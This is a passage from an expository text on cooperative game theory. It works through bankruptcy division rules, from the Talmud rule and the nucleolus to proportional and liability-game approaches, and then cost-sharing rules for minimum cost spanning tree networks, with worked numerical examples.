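The Mishna's three examples also don't determine which rule its author had in mind, because none of the estates exceeds half of the total claims. A rule that Pineles published in 1861 gives the same awards as the Talmud rule up to that point, but divides any additional money as equally as possible without letting anyone exceed her claim. For an estate of 400, his rule gives (83.3, 133.3, 183.3) and the Talmud rule gives (50, 125, 225). The main evidence against his rule is that it would divide the garment into five eighths and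 three eighths.

### The nucleolus

Aumann and Maschler found the garment explanation only after noticing that the Mishna's numbers matched the nucleolus, a game-theoretic solution that was also one of the rival rules for the runway. Schmeidler defined the nucleolus in 1969 using the surplus of a coalition, the amount it receives under a given division minus its value. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The definition leaves out the grand coalition, whose surplus is always zero.

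For an estate of 200, the surpluses in the last game are as follows.

| Coalition | Value | Surplus under the Talmud rule | Surplus under run to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 75 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 75 | 83.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 125 | 116.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 125 | 116.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 |

Creditor 1's surplus is her award x₁. Creditors 2 and 3 together receive 200 − x₁, and their value is 100, so their surplus is 100 − x₁. The smaller of these two surpluses is largest when x₁ = 50. Creditors 2 and 3 split the remaining 150 equally, because any other split would lower the smaller of their surpluses. The same steps for an estate of 300 give 50 to creditor 1, 100 to creditor 2 and 150 to creditor 3. Aumann and Maschler proved that, in every claims problem, the nucleolus of the last game is the Talmud rule's division.

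### Why the rules agree at 300 and part at 200

The Jerusalem Talmud, a separate collection from the Babylonian one, explains the difference at 200. A rabbi named Samuel suggested that creditors 2 and 3 join forces against creditor 1, who then faces a single opponent with a claim of 500. With an estate of 200, creditor 1 concedes 100 and gets half of the other 100. Creditors 2 and 3 divide the remaining 150 according to the garment principle, which gives the Mishna's numbers.

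Pooling the other two creditors leaves creditor 1 with one opponent, so she comes first half the time and receives 50 on average. In the run to the bank, she races against both as separate opponents, so she comes first a third of the time and receives 33.3 on average. The two rules differ in whether they assume that the outsiders act as one block.

For an estate of 300, the assumption makes no difference to her. In the three-way race she collects 100 if she arrives first, or if she arrives second right after creditor 2, who leaves 100 in the bank. This happens in three of the six orders, so she averages 50 again.

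When the estate is 300, the rules give each creditor the same award because the estate is half of the total claims. In the table of arrivals, each creditor's loss in one order equals her award in the reverse order. When the creditors arrive as 1, 2, 3, they lose 0, 0 and 300, and when they arrive as 3, 2, 1, they receive 0, 0 and 300. Each creditor's average loss therefore equals her average award, and since the two add up to her claim, each is half of it. The Talmud rule also treats losses and awards symmetrically, a property that Aumann and Maschler call self-duality. Any self-dual rule gives (50, 100, 150) here, even if it gives different awards from the others at other estates.

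Samuel's method needs a correction for small and large estates. From an estate of 100, it would give 50 to creditor 1 and only 25 each to creditors 2 and 3, although their claims are larger. Aumann and Maschler divide awards equally in such cases, and divide losses equally when the estate is so large that a creditor with a larger claim would lose less than one with a smaller claim. Repeated for larger groups, the corrected method always gives the Talmud rule.

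Bargaining can also lead to the Talmud rule. *A Noncooperative View of Consistent Bankruptcy Rules* (Dagan, Serrano and Volij, 1997) describes a procedure in which a creditor with the highest claim proposes a division, and any other creditor can accept her share or ask a court to divide what she and the proposer hold. Suppose the court follows the garment principle. With an estate of 200, creditor 3 might offer 30 to creditor 1 and 85 to creditor 2, and keep 85. Creditor 2 gains nothing from an appeal. Creditor 1 does appeal, and the court divides the joint 115, giving 50 to creditor 1 and 65 to creditor 3, who would have received 10 more under the Talmud rule. The procedure also works with other principles, so it supports the Talmud rule only if the court, or the society behind it, already accepts the garment principle.

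### Proportional awards, equal awards and equal losses

Three simpler rules can be defined without a cooperative game. The proportional rule pays every creditor the same fraction of her claim, so creditor i receives λcᵢ. The constrained equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than her claim, so creditor i receives min{cᵢ, λ}. The constrained equal losses rule subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that nobody's award falls below zero, so creditor i receives max{0, cᵢ − λ}. In each case, λ is the number that makes the awards add up to the estate.

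| Rule | Estate 100 | Estate 200 | Estate 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the bank | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (33.3, 83.3, 83.3) | (50, 100, 150) |
| Talmud | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (50, 75, 75) | (50, 100, 150) |
| Proportional | (16.7, 33.3, 50) | (33.3, 66.7, 100) | (50, 100, 150) |
| Equal awards | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (66.7, 66.7, 66.7) | (100, 100, 100) |
| Equal losses | (0, 0, 100) | (0, 50, 150) | (0, 100, 200) |

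The philosopher Maimonides (1135–1204) adopted equal awards as law. Among all rules that give a creditor with a larger claim at least as large an award and at least as large a loss, equal awards is best for the smallest creditor and equal losses is best for the largest.

With an estate of 200, the proportional and equal-losses rules give creditor 3 more than creditor 2. Neither game could justify this, because swapping creditors 2 and 3 never changes a coalition's value. A creditor who claims 300 from an estate of 200 can collect no more than one who claims 200. Aumann and Maschler mention the view that the part of a debt that exceeds the estate is irrelevant, since "you cannot get more than there is". The proportional rule rests on the opposite view, that every euro of debt deserves the same treatment.

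The proportional rule also protects against manipulation. Suppose creditor 3 transfers two thirds of her claim to two friends, so that each of the three claims 100. Under equal awards, the five claimants get 40 each from an estate of 200, and creditor 3's group collects 120 instead of the 66.7 she would have received alone. Under the proportional rule, the group still collects 100. The same question arose with the runway, where it mattered whether airlines or landings counted as agents. Courts normally pay unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims, a principle called pari passu.

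Experiments suggest that most people also find proportional division fair, at least when their own money is not at stake. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, had 300 students play laboratory games. Three of the games gave one player the power to impose a particular rule, and the students soon converged on that rule. In a fourth, the players could settle on any rule as long as they coordinated, and they overwhelmingly chose the proportional one. Another 164 students answered a questionnaire as impartial arbitrators, and 90% of them usually chose the proportional rule too. But when Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, let people bargain freely, their agreements came closest to equal awards. One likely reason is that someone with a small claim can refuse a bargain but not an arbitrator's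 decision. In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, by Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015), 109 students earned real money in small firms, some of which then went bankrupt, and divided what was left between pairs of other participants. About 85% followed the proportional rule, a smaller group followed equal losses, and nobody appeared to follow the Talmud rule. The Talmud and proportional rules coincide when a firm can pay exactly half its debts, so only the other cases could distinguish them.

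### When the insolvent firm chooses whom to pay

So far the estate has been a passive sum of money. A firm that cannot pay its debts may still be able to choose whom it pays first, and it can use this choice to bargain. Csóka and Herings (2017), in *Liability Games*, therefore make the firm a player alongside its creditors. Let A be the value of its assets and c(S) the total claims of the creditors in coalition S. If the firm is insolvent, the value of S is

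v(S) = min{A, c(S)} if the firm belongs to S

v(S) = max{0, A − c(creditors outside S)} if it does not

The firm pays the creditors in its own coalition first and the others afterwards. A set of creditors therefore has its first-game value if the firm is in their coalition and its last-game value otherwise. The values of a coalition and its outsiders add up to A, because the side with the firm is paid first and the other side gets what is left. The liability game is thus its own dual.

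If the firm is solvent, the order does not matter. Every creditor can secure her full claim with or without the firm, and the firm can secure what remains. This is the only division in the core.

The core is empty when an insolvent firm has two or more creditors. In an example from Csóka and Herings, a firm with assets of 12 owes 6 to creditor 1 and 9 to creditor 2. If the firm keeps anything, the creditors receive less than the 12 they could secure as a pair. If it keeps nothing, creditor 1 must receive the 6 it could secure with the firm, and creditor 2 the 9 it could secure with the firm, but these total 15, more than the firm has. Both the Shapley value and the nucleolus give 1 to the firm, 4 to creditor 1 and 7 to creditor 2. *The concede-and-divide rule for liability problems*, by Chai, Gong and colleagues, shows that with at most two creditors, all solutions that meet two basic requirements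 agree, as the Shapley value and the nucleolus do here.

The firm has power because it can move the creditors who join it from the back of the queue to the front. In the Talmud's case with assets of 200, the firm adds nothing on its own or when it joins all three creditors. It adds 100 to creditor 1 and 100 to the pair of creditors 2 and 3. It adds 200 to creditor 2, to creditor 3, and to either of them together with creditor 1. Each of these six groups arrives before the firm, with the other creditors after it, in one-twelfth of the possible orders. The firm's Shapley value is therefore 1,000/12 = 83.3, more than any of its creditors receives.

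| Assets | Firm | Creditor 1 | Creditor 2 | Creditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 50 |
| 300 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |

The firm's share falls from 100 to 50 when its assets grow from 300 to 500. The creditors have less to fear from being last because the assets are now only 100 short of the claims. *On the Shapley value of liability games* (Csóka, Illés and Solymosi, 2020) proves that creditors never lose when the assets grow, whereas the firm can gain or lose. It also shows that the firm can keep nearly all of the assets if there are many creditors and each claims at least the assets' full value. With nine such creditors, the firm keeps 80%. The nucleolus never leaves the firm more than half of the assets.

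A bankrupt firm can keep some of its assets in this model because it can threaten to pay the other creditors instead. It loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since it ends up with nothing if the talks fail. But the threat works only if the firm is free to choose whom to pay, and a court that divides the assets proportionally takes that freedom away. The model therefore fits private negotiations and indebted countries better than bankruptcy proceedings. Csóka and Herings cite studies of countries in default whose creditors gave up 30 to 40% of the debt. Those figures do not test the model, because creditors also lose money when a debtor pays out everything it has. A test would have to compare what debtors could have paid with what they did pay.

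## Connecting users to a source at least cost

For networks, the order in which a coalition and the outsiders go affects which divisions are acceptable. It had no effect in the airport and claims problems because the two games were dual.

In a minimum cost spanning tree problem, any user can build a link to any other user or to the source that supplies them all. Each link has a fixed cost, however many users it serves. *Cooperative games for minimum cost spanning tree problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2020) gives the examples of towns that draw power from one plant and villagers who had to pay for pipes between their houses and a water supplier.

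Suppose there are three users and the links have the following costs.

| | Source | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| User 2 | 4 | 1 | – | 2 |
| User 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

Three direct links to the source would cost 10. The cheapest network never needs a loop, because removing one link from a loop leaves everyone connected. It is therefore a spanning tree, a set of links with exactly one path from each user to the source.

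Prim's 1957 algorithm finds the cheapest tree. It starts at the source and repeatedly adds the cheapest link that connects another user, either directly to the source or through users already connected. Here the cheapest first link costs 3 and can go to user 1 or user 3. If it goes to user 1, users 2 and 3 can each join user 1 for 1, and the total is 5. If it goes to user 3, user 1 joins user 3 for 1, user 2 joins user 1 for 1, and the total is again 5.

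The algorithm never has to undo a choice. If a tree lacks the link that the algorithm would add next, adding this link creates a loop, and the loop must contain another link between the connected and the unconnected users. That other link costs at least as much, so replacing it with the new link does not make the tree more expensive.

### Connecting first

In 1976, Bird turned the problem into a cooperative game in which a coalition connects while the outsiders have built nothing, and can use only its own members' locations. As with the runway, the externality is positive, so this first game is the pessimistic one. Alone, users 1, 2 and 3 would pay 3, 4 and 3. Users 1 and 2 would pay 4 as a pair, and so would users 1 and 3. Users 2 and 3 would pay 5, because without user 1 they have to use the link between them, which costs 2.

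In the core, users 1 and 2 together pay at most 4 of the total cost of 5, so user 3 pays at least 1. By the same argument, user 2 pays at least 1. User 1 may pay nothing, because connecting users 2 and 3 would cost 5 even without user 1. The core is the four-sided region with corners (3, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3), (0, 2, 3) and (0, 4, 1).

### Bird's rule

Bird also proposed that each user pay for the first link on his path to the source in the cheapest tree. If user 1 has the direct link, the payments are (3, 1, 1). If user 3 has it, they are (1, 1, 3). When several trees are cheapest, the usual extension of the rule averages over all the orders in which the algorithm could break ties. Here users 1 and 3 each go first in half of the orders, so the average is (2, 1, 2).

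Bird's rule gives a division in the core. Suppose a coalition builds its own network, and the outsiders then build the links the rule charges them for. Everyone is now connected, because each outsider's path leads either to the source or to a member of the coalition. This network costs at least as much as the cheapest tree, whose cost equals the sum of everyone's payments under the rule. Subtracting the outsiders' payments from both sides, the coalition's own network costs at least as much as its members pay under the rule. The argument holds for every cheapest tree, so the average of the divisions from all cheapest trees is also in the core.

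The weakness of the rule is that tiny changes in costs can shift large amounts between users. If user 1's direct link cost 2.99 instead of 3, he would certainly go first and pay 2.99. If it cost 3.01, user 3 would go first and user 1 would pay only 1, so he would gain if his own link cost more.

This also gives users a reason to hide links. If user 1 pretends that he cannot build a direct link, his payment falls from 2 to 1 and user 3's rises from 2 to 3. *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a user lowers his payment from 3 to 2 by cutting a link.

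### Kar's rule

Kar proposed using the Shapley value of Bird's game in 2002. Its marginal contributions are as follows.

| Order of arrival | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.17 | 2.17 | 1.67 |

User 1 pays least because his location is the most useful. In three of the six orders, his arrival adds nothing to the group's total cost, because the cheaper route he gives the others saves as much as his own connection costs.

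This division is in the core because the game is concave, but spanning tree games are not always concave. Suppose user 2's direct link costs 10 instead of 4. The cheapest tree doesn't use that link in either case, so it still costs 5, and only user 2's cost of connecting alone changes. Kar's rule now charges the users (0.17, 4.17, 0.67). Users 1 and 2 together pay 4.33 but could connect by themselves for 4, so this division is outside the core.

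The rule rewards both of user 2's neighbours for helping him avoid his expensive link, although he needs only one of them. Trudeau (2010), in *Linking the Kar and Folk Solutions Through a Problem Separation Property*, uses an extreme case of this to show that Kar's rule can choose an allocation outside the core. With the paper's costs multiplied by six, user 3's link to the source costs 6 and every other link is free, so all three users can be connected for nothing. Under Kar's rule, user 3 pays 2, and users 1 and 2 receive 1 each. User 3 and either neighbour therefore pay 1 together, although the two of them could connect for nothing. User 3 is in the same position as the seller in the violin market, with two neighbours competing to help him.

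*An Efficient Characterization of Submodular Spanning Tree Games (2019)* examines which networks have a concave, also called submodular, game. In those networks, Kar's rule is always in the core.

### When the outsiders are already connected

*The optimistic TU game in minimum cost spanning tree problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2006) makes the opposite assumption to Bird's. Outsiders are already connected, and a coalition can connect through them, paying only for the links it adds. In the example, a single user pays 1, because each user can link to another for 1. Users 2 and 3 each connect to user 1 and pay 2 in total. The other pairs also pay 2.

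If the two games were dual, each coalition's optimistic cost would be 5 minus what the outsiders pay when they connect first. The table's last column shows this difference.

| Coalition | Connects first (pessimistic) | Connects last (optimistic) | 5 minus the outsiders' cost of connecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
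| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns differ for user 1 and for the pair of users 1 and 3. If users 2 and 3 connect first, they build a direct link to the source at a cost of 3 and the link between them at a cost of 2. User 1 then joins at a cost of 1, which makes the total 6 instead of 5. Users 2 and 3 have no reason to consider that user 1 would offer them a cheaper route. If user 2 connects first, the direct link costs 4. Users 1 and 3 then together pay 2, and the total is again 6.

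The early builders of a network, unlike those of a runway, choose a route, and the best route depends on who else will connect. Building in turn can therefore lead to an inefficient network, and the duality fails.

Because the games are not dual, the optimistic game adds its own restrictions. Its core is empty because the three users would each pay at most 1, leaving 2 of the total cost uncovered. Each user would rather wait for the others to connect first. The anti-core requires each user to pay at least 1, which also satisfies the conditions for pairs. It is the triangle with corners (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3).

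The triangle lies inside the core of the pessimistic game, as a general theorem about such pairs of games implies. It omits only the divisions in that core where user 1 pays less than 1, such as (0, 3, 2). Users 2 and 3 could not pay less by breaking away from such a division, but user 1 pays less than it costs to connect him even when everyone else is already connected.

### The irreducible core

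Bird had reached the same triangle in another way. Many links never appear in a cheapest tree, yet their costs affect what coalitions pay in the pessimistic game. He therefore lowered the cost of every link as far as possible without lowering the total cost of the cheapest tree, which produces the irreducible cost matrix.

The calculation starts from any cheapest tree. The direct link between each pair of locations then gets the cost of the most expensive link on the path between them in the tree. The steps for the tree in which users 2 and 3 connect through user 1 are as follows.

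- The links in the tree keep their costs, which are 3 between the source and user 1, and 1 between user 1 and each of the others.
- The path from the source to user 2 has links that cost 3 and 1, so the direct link falls from 4 to 3.
- The path from the source to user 3 also has links that cost 3 and 1, so the direct link stays at 3.
- The path from user 2 to user 3 has two links that cost 1, so the direct link falls from 2 to 1.

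The costs cannot fall any further, because a direct link that cost less than the most expensive link on the path could replace that link and make the tree cheaper. The other cheapest tree, in which user 3 has the direct link, gives the same matrix.

| | Source | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| User 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| User 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |

With these costs, a coalition that connects first pays 3 if it has one user, 4 if it has two and 5 if it has all three. The core of this game is the irreducible core. In it, each pair pays at most 4, so the remaining user pays at least 1, which is the condition for the anti-core of the optimistic game.

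Two results of Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga explain why the two sets coincide in every network. First, the optimistic game is the same for the original and the irreducible costs. Once the outsiders are connected, a coalition can always connect at least cost using only links from a cheapest tree, so the costs of all other links are irrelevant. Second, the two games are dual when the costs are irreducible, which means that one group's cost of connecting first and the other users' cost of joining afterwards add up to the cost of a cheapest tree. For example, if users 2 and 3 connect first, they now pay 3 + 1 = 4 and user 1 joins for 1, for a total of 5. The costs add up in this way because every least-cost choice by the first group belongs to some cheapest tree.

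Atay and Trudeau point out that the irreducible core can therefore be found without the irreducible matrix, using only the original costs and the assumption that outsiders are already connected. This also gives a reason to accept the irreducible core, because the condition that no group should pay less than the cost of joining a finished network has a clear meaning, while lowering the costs of unused links looks like a mathematical convenience.

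### The folk rule

In the optimistic game, the first user to arrive pays 1, the second pays 1 and the third pays 3. Each user is equally likely to arrive in each position, so the Shapley value charges each user 5/3. In the irreducible version of the pessimistic game, the users pay 3, 1 and 1 in order of arrival, so the Shapley value is again 5/3 each. The two Shapley values are equal in every network because the two games are dual.

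This division is the folk rule. Feltkamp, Tijs and Muto first defined it in 1994 using Kruskal's algorithm, which builds the cheapest tree by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining link anywhere in the network that doesn't create a loop. Each user starts with an obligation of 1. When a link joins users into a group of k that has not reached the source, each member's obligation becomes 1/k. When the group reaches the source, the obligations fall to 0. For each new link, a user pays the link's cost multiplied by the fall in that user's obligation.

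| Link added | Cost | User 1 pays | User 2 pays | User 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Source to 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

The second link, for example, reduces users 1 and 2's obligations from 1/2 to 1/3 each and user 3's from 1 to 1/3.

Trudeau gives a formula by Bogomolnaia and Moulin that avoids the steps. Let c\*₀ᵢ be the irreducible cost of user i's link to the source, and list the irreducible costs of his links to the other users from the cheapest, d₁, to the most expensive, dₙ₋₁. User i then pays

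yᵢ = c\*₀ᵢ/n + Σ min{dₖ, c\*₀ᵢ} / [k(k + 1)]

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, n − 1. In the example, this is 3/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 5/3.

The payments are equal here only because the three users have identical irreducible costs. If the link between users 1 and 3 cost 2 instead of 1, the cheapest tree would cost 6, and the folk rule would charge 1.83 each to users 1 and 2 and 2.33 to user 3.

### The case from monotonicity

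In that last example, all three users pay more under the folk rule when the link between users 1 and 3 becomes more expensive. Under Kar's rule, the payments change from (1.17, 2.17, 1.67) to (1.67, 2.17, 2.17), so users 1 and 3 each pay 0.5 more and user 2 pays the same as before. One of the conditions Kar used to single out his rule is that if only the cost between two users changes, both must gain or lose the same amount.

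Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga defend the folk rule in *A fair rule in minimum cost spanning tree problems* with two other conditions. Solidarity requires that nobody pays less when some links become more expensive and none becomes cheaper. Population monotonicity requires that nobody pays more when new users join.

Kar's rule violates both. When the cost of user 2's direct link rose from 4 to 10, the payments of users 1 and 3 each fell by 1, although nobody would have built the link at either price. If this link costs 10 and user 3 is absent, Kar's rule pays 1.5 to user 1, the only person who can help user 2 avoid it. When user 3 joins and can also help, user 1 has to pay 0.17 instead. User 1 would then have a reason to keep user 3 out, even though user 3 lowers the network's cost per user.

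The folk rule meets both conditions. Users 1 and 2 each pay 2 when they are the only users and 1.67 once user 3 joins, whether user 2's direct link costs 4 or 10. Solidarity also removes the incentive to hide links, because hiding a link has the same effect as making it very expensive, which cannot reduce anyone's payment.

| Property | Bird | Kar | Folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the core | yes | no | yes |
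| Small changes in costs have small effects | no | yes | yes |
| Nobody receives money | yes | no | yes |
| Nobody gains if only his own link becomes more expensive | no | yes | yes |
| Solidarity | no | no | yes |
| Population monotonicity | no | no | yes |

Solidarity and population monotonicity do not determine a single division. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga showed in *Characterization of monotonic rules in minimum cost spanning tree problems* (2013) that, together, the rules satisfying both conditions produce exactly the divisions in the irreducible core. Any such rule must therefore charge user 1 at least 1 in the example, but some would charge (3, 1, 1) and others (1, 1, 3). Bird's rule also always gives a division in the irreducible core, yet it violates both conditions.

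A third condition leaves only the folk rule. Suppose every user's link to the source costs the same, no link between users costs more than that, and the links to the source all become more expensive by the same amount. The users must then share the extra cost equally. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga do not claim that every fair rule must meet this condition, since one could also divide the extra cost in proportion to what the users paid before.

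They also concede that solidarity excludes some reasonable divisions. In their example, user 1 can connect to the source for 10 and user 2 can connect to user 1 for 2. The users could split the cost of user 1's link equally and have user 2 pay for the link between them, which gives (5, 7). If user 2 could also connect directly to the source for 10, the users would be in identical positions and would pay 6 each. Solidarity requires the same division if user 2's direct link costs 90, because the cheapest tree has not changed. Anyone who thinks user 2's poor location should matter will therefore reject solidarity.

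### What a good location is worth

Trudeau defends Kar's rule. He accepts that its failure to stay in the core is a defect, but he does not consider its negative payments one. If users own their locations, a user who lets others connect through him provides something of value and may deserve a payment. His example is Ukraine, which received transit fees from the Russian company Gazprom for gas sent to Europe through its territory.

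Under the folk rule, such advantages affect what users are charged only if they change the cheapest tree. In the three-user network, user 1's links to user 3 and to the source are cheaper than user 2's, but the folk rule charges both users the same. Kar's rule charges user 1 exactly 1 less than user 2.

A network with two users shows where the rules part. Suppose that user 1 can reach the source for free, that the link between the users is also free, and that user 2's direct link costs 1. Connecting both costs nothing if user 2 goes through user 1. The folk rule says that user 2 should pay nothing, and Kar's rule that he should pay 1/2 to user 1. Trudeau shows that six conditions, which both rules satisfy, leave only the weighted combinations of the two rules, and that the payment a in this small problem determines the weights:

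payments = (1 − 2a) × folk rule + 2a × Kar's rule

This is the folk rule at a = 0 and Kar's rule at a = 1/2. At a = 1, user 1 receives the whole saving, and the three-user network is divided as (0.67, 2.67, 1.67). The rule never charges a user more than the cost of his own direct link exactly when a is between 0 and 1. Only a = 0 gives a division in the core for every network, so rewarding locations in this way means that in some networks a group will want to leave.

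Users' cost shares depend partly on whether they can refuse access to their locations. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga's review describes a third game, the public game, in which a coalition may build links through outsiders' locations if it pays for them. If user 2's direct link to the source costs 10, he alone would pay 10 in Bird's game but only 4 in the public game, where he could build a route through user 1. The Shapley value is then again (1.17, 2.17, 1.67), which is in the core. A villager who can lay a pipe across common land should therefore owe his neighbour less than one who has to cross the neighbour's garden.

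Trudeau (2012), in *A new stable and more responsive cost sharing solution*, offers a compromise that is always in the core but takes more account of locations than the folk rule. It lowers the costs of fewer links before calculating the Shapley value. For each pair of locations, it finds the loop through both whose most expensive link is cheapest. If the direct link between the pair costs more than that link, it lowers the direct link's cost to match.

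In the three-user network, a loop runs from the source through users 1, 2 and 3 and back, and its most expensive links cost 3. The cost of user 2's direct link therefore falls to 3, whether it was originally 4 or 10. The link between users 2 and 3 still costs 2, because the only cheaper route runs through user 1 and every loop through users 2 and 3 includes a link costing at least 2. This adjustment makes the game concave in every network, and here the Shapley value is (1.33, 1.83, 1.83).

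| Rule | User 2's direct link costs 4 | User 2's direct link costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Kar | (1.17, 2.17, 1.67) | (0.17, 4.17, 0.67) |
| Trudeau's compromise | (1.33, 1.83, 1.83) | (1.33, 1.83, 1.83) |
| Folk | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |

The compromise rewards user 1 for providing a cheap connection between users 2 and 3, which only he can do, but it does not reward users 1 and 3 for helping user 2 avoid his direct link, since either of them could do so. Because user 1 still pays less than user 2, the compromise necessarily loses some of the monotonicity that the folk rule guarantees in other networks.

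### How hard the rules are to calculate

Kar's rule depends on the cheapest tree for every coalition of users. Three users form only seven coalitions, but 50 form about 1,100 trillion. In 2012, Ando proved that calculating the rule exactly is #P-hard, even if every link costs either 0 or 1. This means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Fast exact methods are known only for special networks.

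Kar's rule can be approximated by drawing orders of arrival at random and averaging the marginal contributions. Earlier methods limited the absolute error, which can be large compared with a small payment. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (Jimbo and Matsui, 2026) limits the relative error instead. This is difficult because a user's payment can be zero even if he affects the costs of others. For example, when two users' direct links to the source cost 1 and 4 and the link between them costs 2, Kar's rule charges them 0 and 3. An estimate of the first payment must then be exact to be within 10% of the true value.

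They therefore estimate savings instead of payments. A coalition's saving is the total cost of its members' direct links minus the cost of its cheapest tree. In the three-user network, all three users save 10 − 5 = 5, and the Shapley value divides this as (1.83, 1.83, 1.33). Subtracting these amounts from the direct link costs of 3, 4 and 3 gives Kar's payments.

Savings are easier to work with than costs because adding a user to a group never reduces the group's savings. If all links cost 0 or 1, a user's share of the savings is either zero or at least 1/[n(n − 1)], so a nonzero share is never too small for random sampling to detect. It is easy to check which users have a share of zero, because their link to any other user costs at least as much as each of the two users' direct links to the source.

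For such networks, a relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is certain after

M = n²(n − 1)⁴ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random orders. For other costs, the 2 in the logarithm becomes 2H, where H is the number of different positive link costs. Each order takes a time proportional to n², so the total time grows as a power of n instead of doubling with each new user.

The guarantee is of little use for small networks. For ten users, the formula requires about 68 million orders to keep the error within 10% with a probability of 75%, although only 3.6 million different orders exist. The formula requires fewer orders than there are coalitions only when the network has about 40 users or more. For 50 users, it requires 1.5 trillion orders. In experiments with three to ten users, Jimbo and Matsui found that the number of orders needed in practice was consistent with the formula. The guarantee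 also applies to the error as a share of a user's savings, not his bill. In the three-user network, an error of 10% in user 1's savings of 1.83 would change his bill of 1.17 by 16%.

Ando and Kato showed in 2010 that the folk rule can be calculated exactly in time proportional to n² for n users. This is about as long as it takes to read the list of link costs, which has 1,275 entries for 50 users. The nucleolus is NP-hard to calculate for Bird's game, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, but with irreducible costs it coincides with the folk rule and can be calculated just as quickly.

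## Users who wait for others to build the network

If a division is in the core of Bird's game, no group can save money by building its own network. Hendrickx, Thijssen and Borm (2011), in *Minimum cost spanning tree games and spillover stability*, object that a user can also leave and build nothing. Under (3, 1, 1), one of the two divisions that Bird's rule can give in the three-user network, user 1 pays 3 for the link to the source. No group that includes him could save money by building for itself, but if he drops out and either of the others connects, he can link to that neighbour for 1.

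### The cost of joining late

Hendrickx and colleagues therefore add a second list of costs to Bird's game. A spillover game gives the cost c(S) of each coalition S when it connects by itself and, for each user i outside S, the spillover zᵢ(S), which is i's cost of joining once S is connected. This is the cost of the cheapest link from i to the source or a member of S.

| Who has connected | Their cost | User 1 joins for | User 2 joins for | User 3 joins for |
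|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| All three | 5 | – | – | – |

A larger group of builders offers more places to link to, so a user's joining cost never rises as the group grows.

Waiting shifts costs onto the builders and may raise the total cost. It never lowers the total, because the builders' network and the latecomers' links together connect everyone and so cost at least as much as the cheapest tree. If user 2 builds alone for 4 and the others join him for 1 and 2, the total is 7 instead of 5. Hendrickx and colleagues also prove that, in every spanning tree problem, the saving from turning latecomers into builders never shrinks when more latecomers take part. They call this property spillover concavity, and it holds even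 when Bird's game is not concave.

Customers who share the cost of a travelling salesman's tour face the same temptation to wait for others. The tour may pass close to people who did not pay for it, and they can then invite him for less.

A partition function gives a coalition only one cost for each way of grouping the users, so it cannot record who builds. Suppose all three users act separately. User 3 pays 3 if he builds, 1 if user 1 has built and 2 if user 2 has built, but the grouping is the same in each case, so a partition function can include only one of these costs. Hendrickx and colleagues avoid the problem by making one coalition the builder and treating each outsider individually. With three users, their model needs 16 numbers (7 costs and 9 spillovers), while a partition function needs 10. With ten users, it needs 6,133 instead of 562,595, because it ignores how the outsiders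 might group themselves.

### The only stable division

Hendrickx and colleagues call a division of the cost spillover stable if every user pays at least his lowest spillover and at most his highest. A user's spillover is his cost of joining after some non-empty group of other users has built the network. It is lowest when everyone else is connected and highest when the only other connected user is the one least useful to him.

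User 1 must pay exactly 1, because he can join either neighbour for that amount. Users 2 and 3 must each pay between 1 and 2. The three upper limits add up to 5, the cost of the tree, so (1, 2, 2) is the only spillover stable division. Bird's divisions are not spillover stable, because (3, 1, 1) charges user 1 too much and (1, 1, 3) charges user 3 too much.

The other rules also fail the test. User 1 would rather wait than pay 1.17 under Kar's rule, 1.33 under Trudeau's compromise or 1.67 under the folk rule.

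The lower limits are already known from the anti-core of the optimistic game, where no user may pay less than the cost of joining a finished network. The upper limits are new. They use joining costs to cap what a user pays, because a user who could join cheaply has a reason to refuse a high bill.

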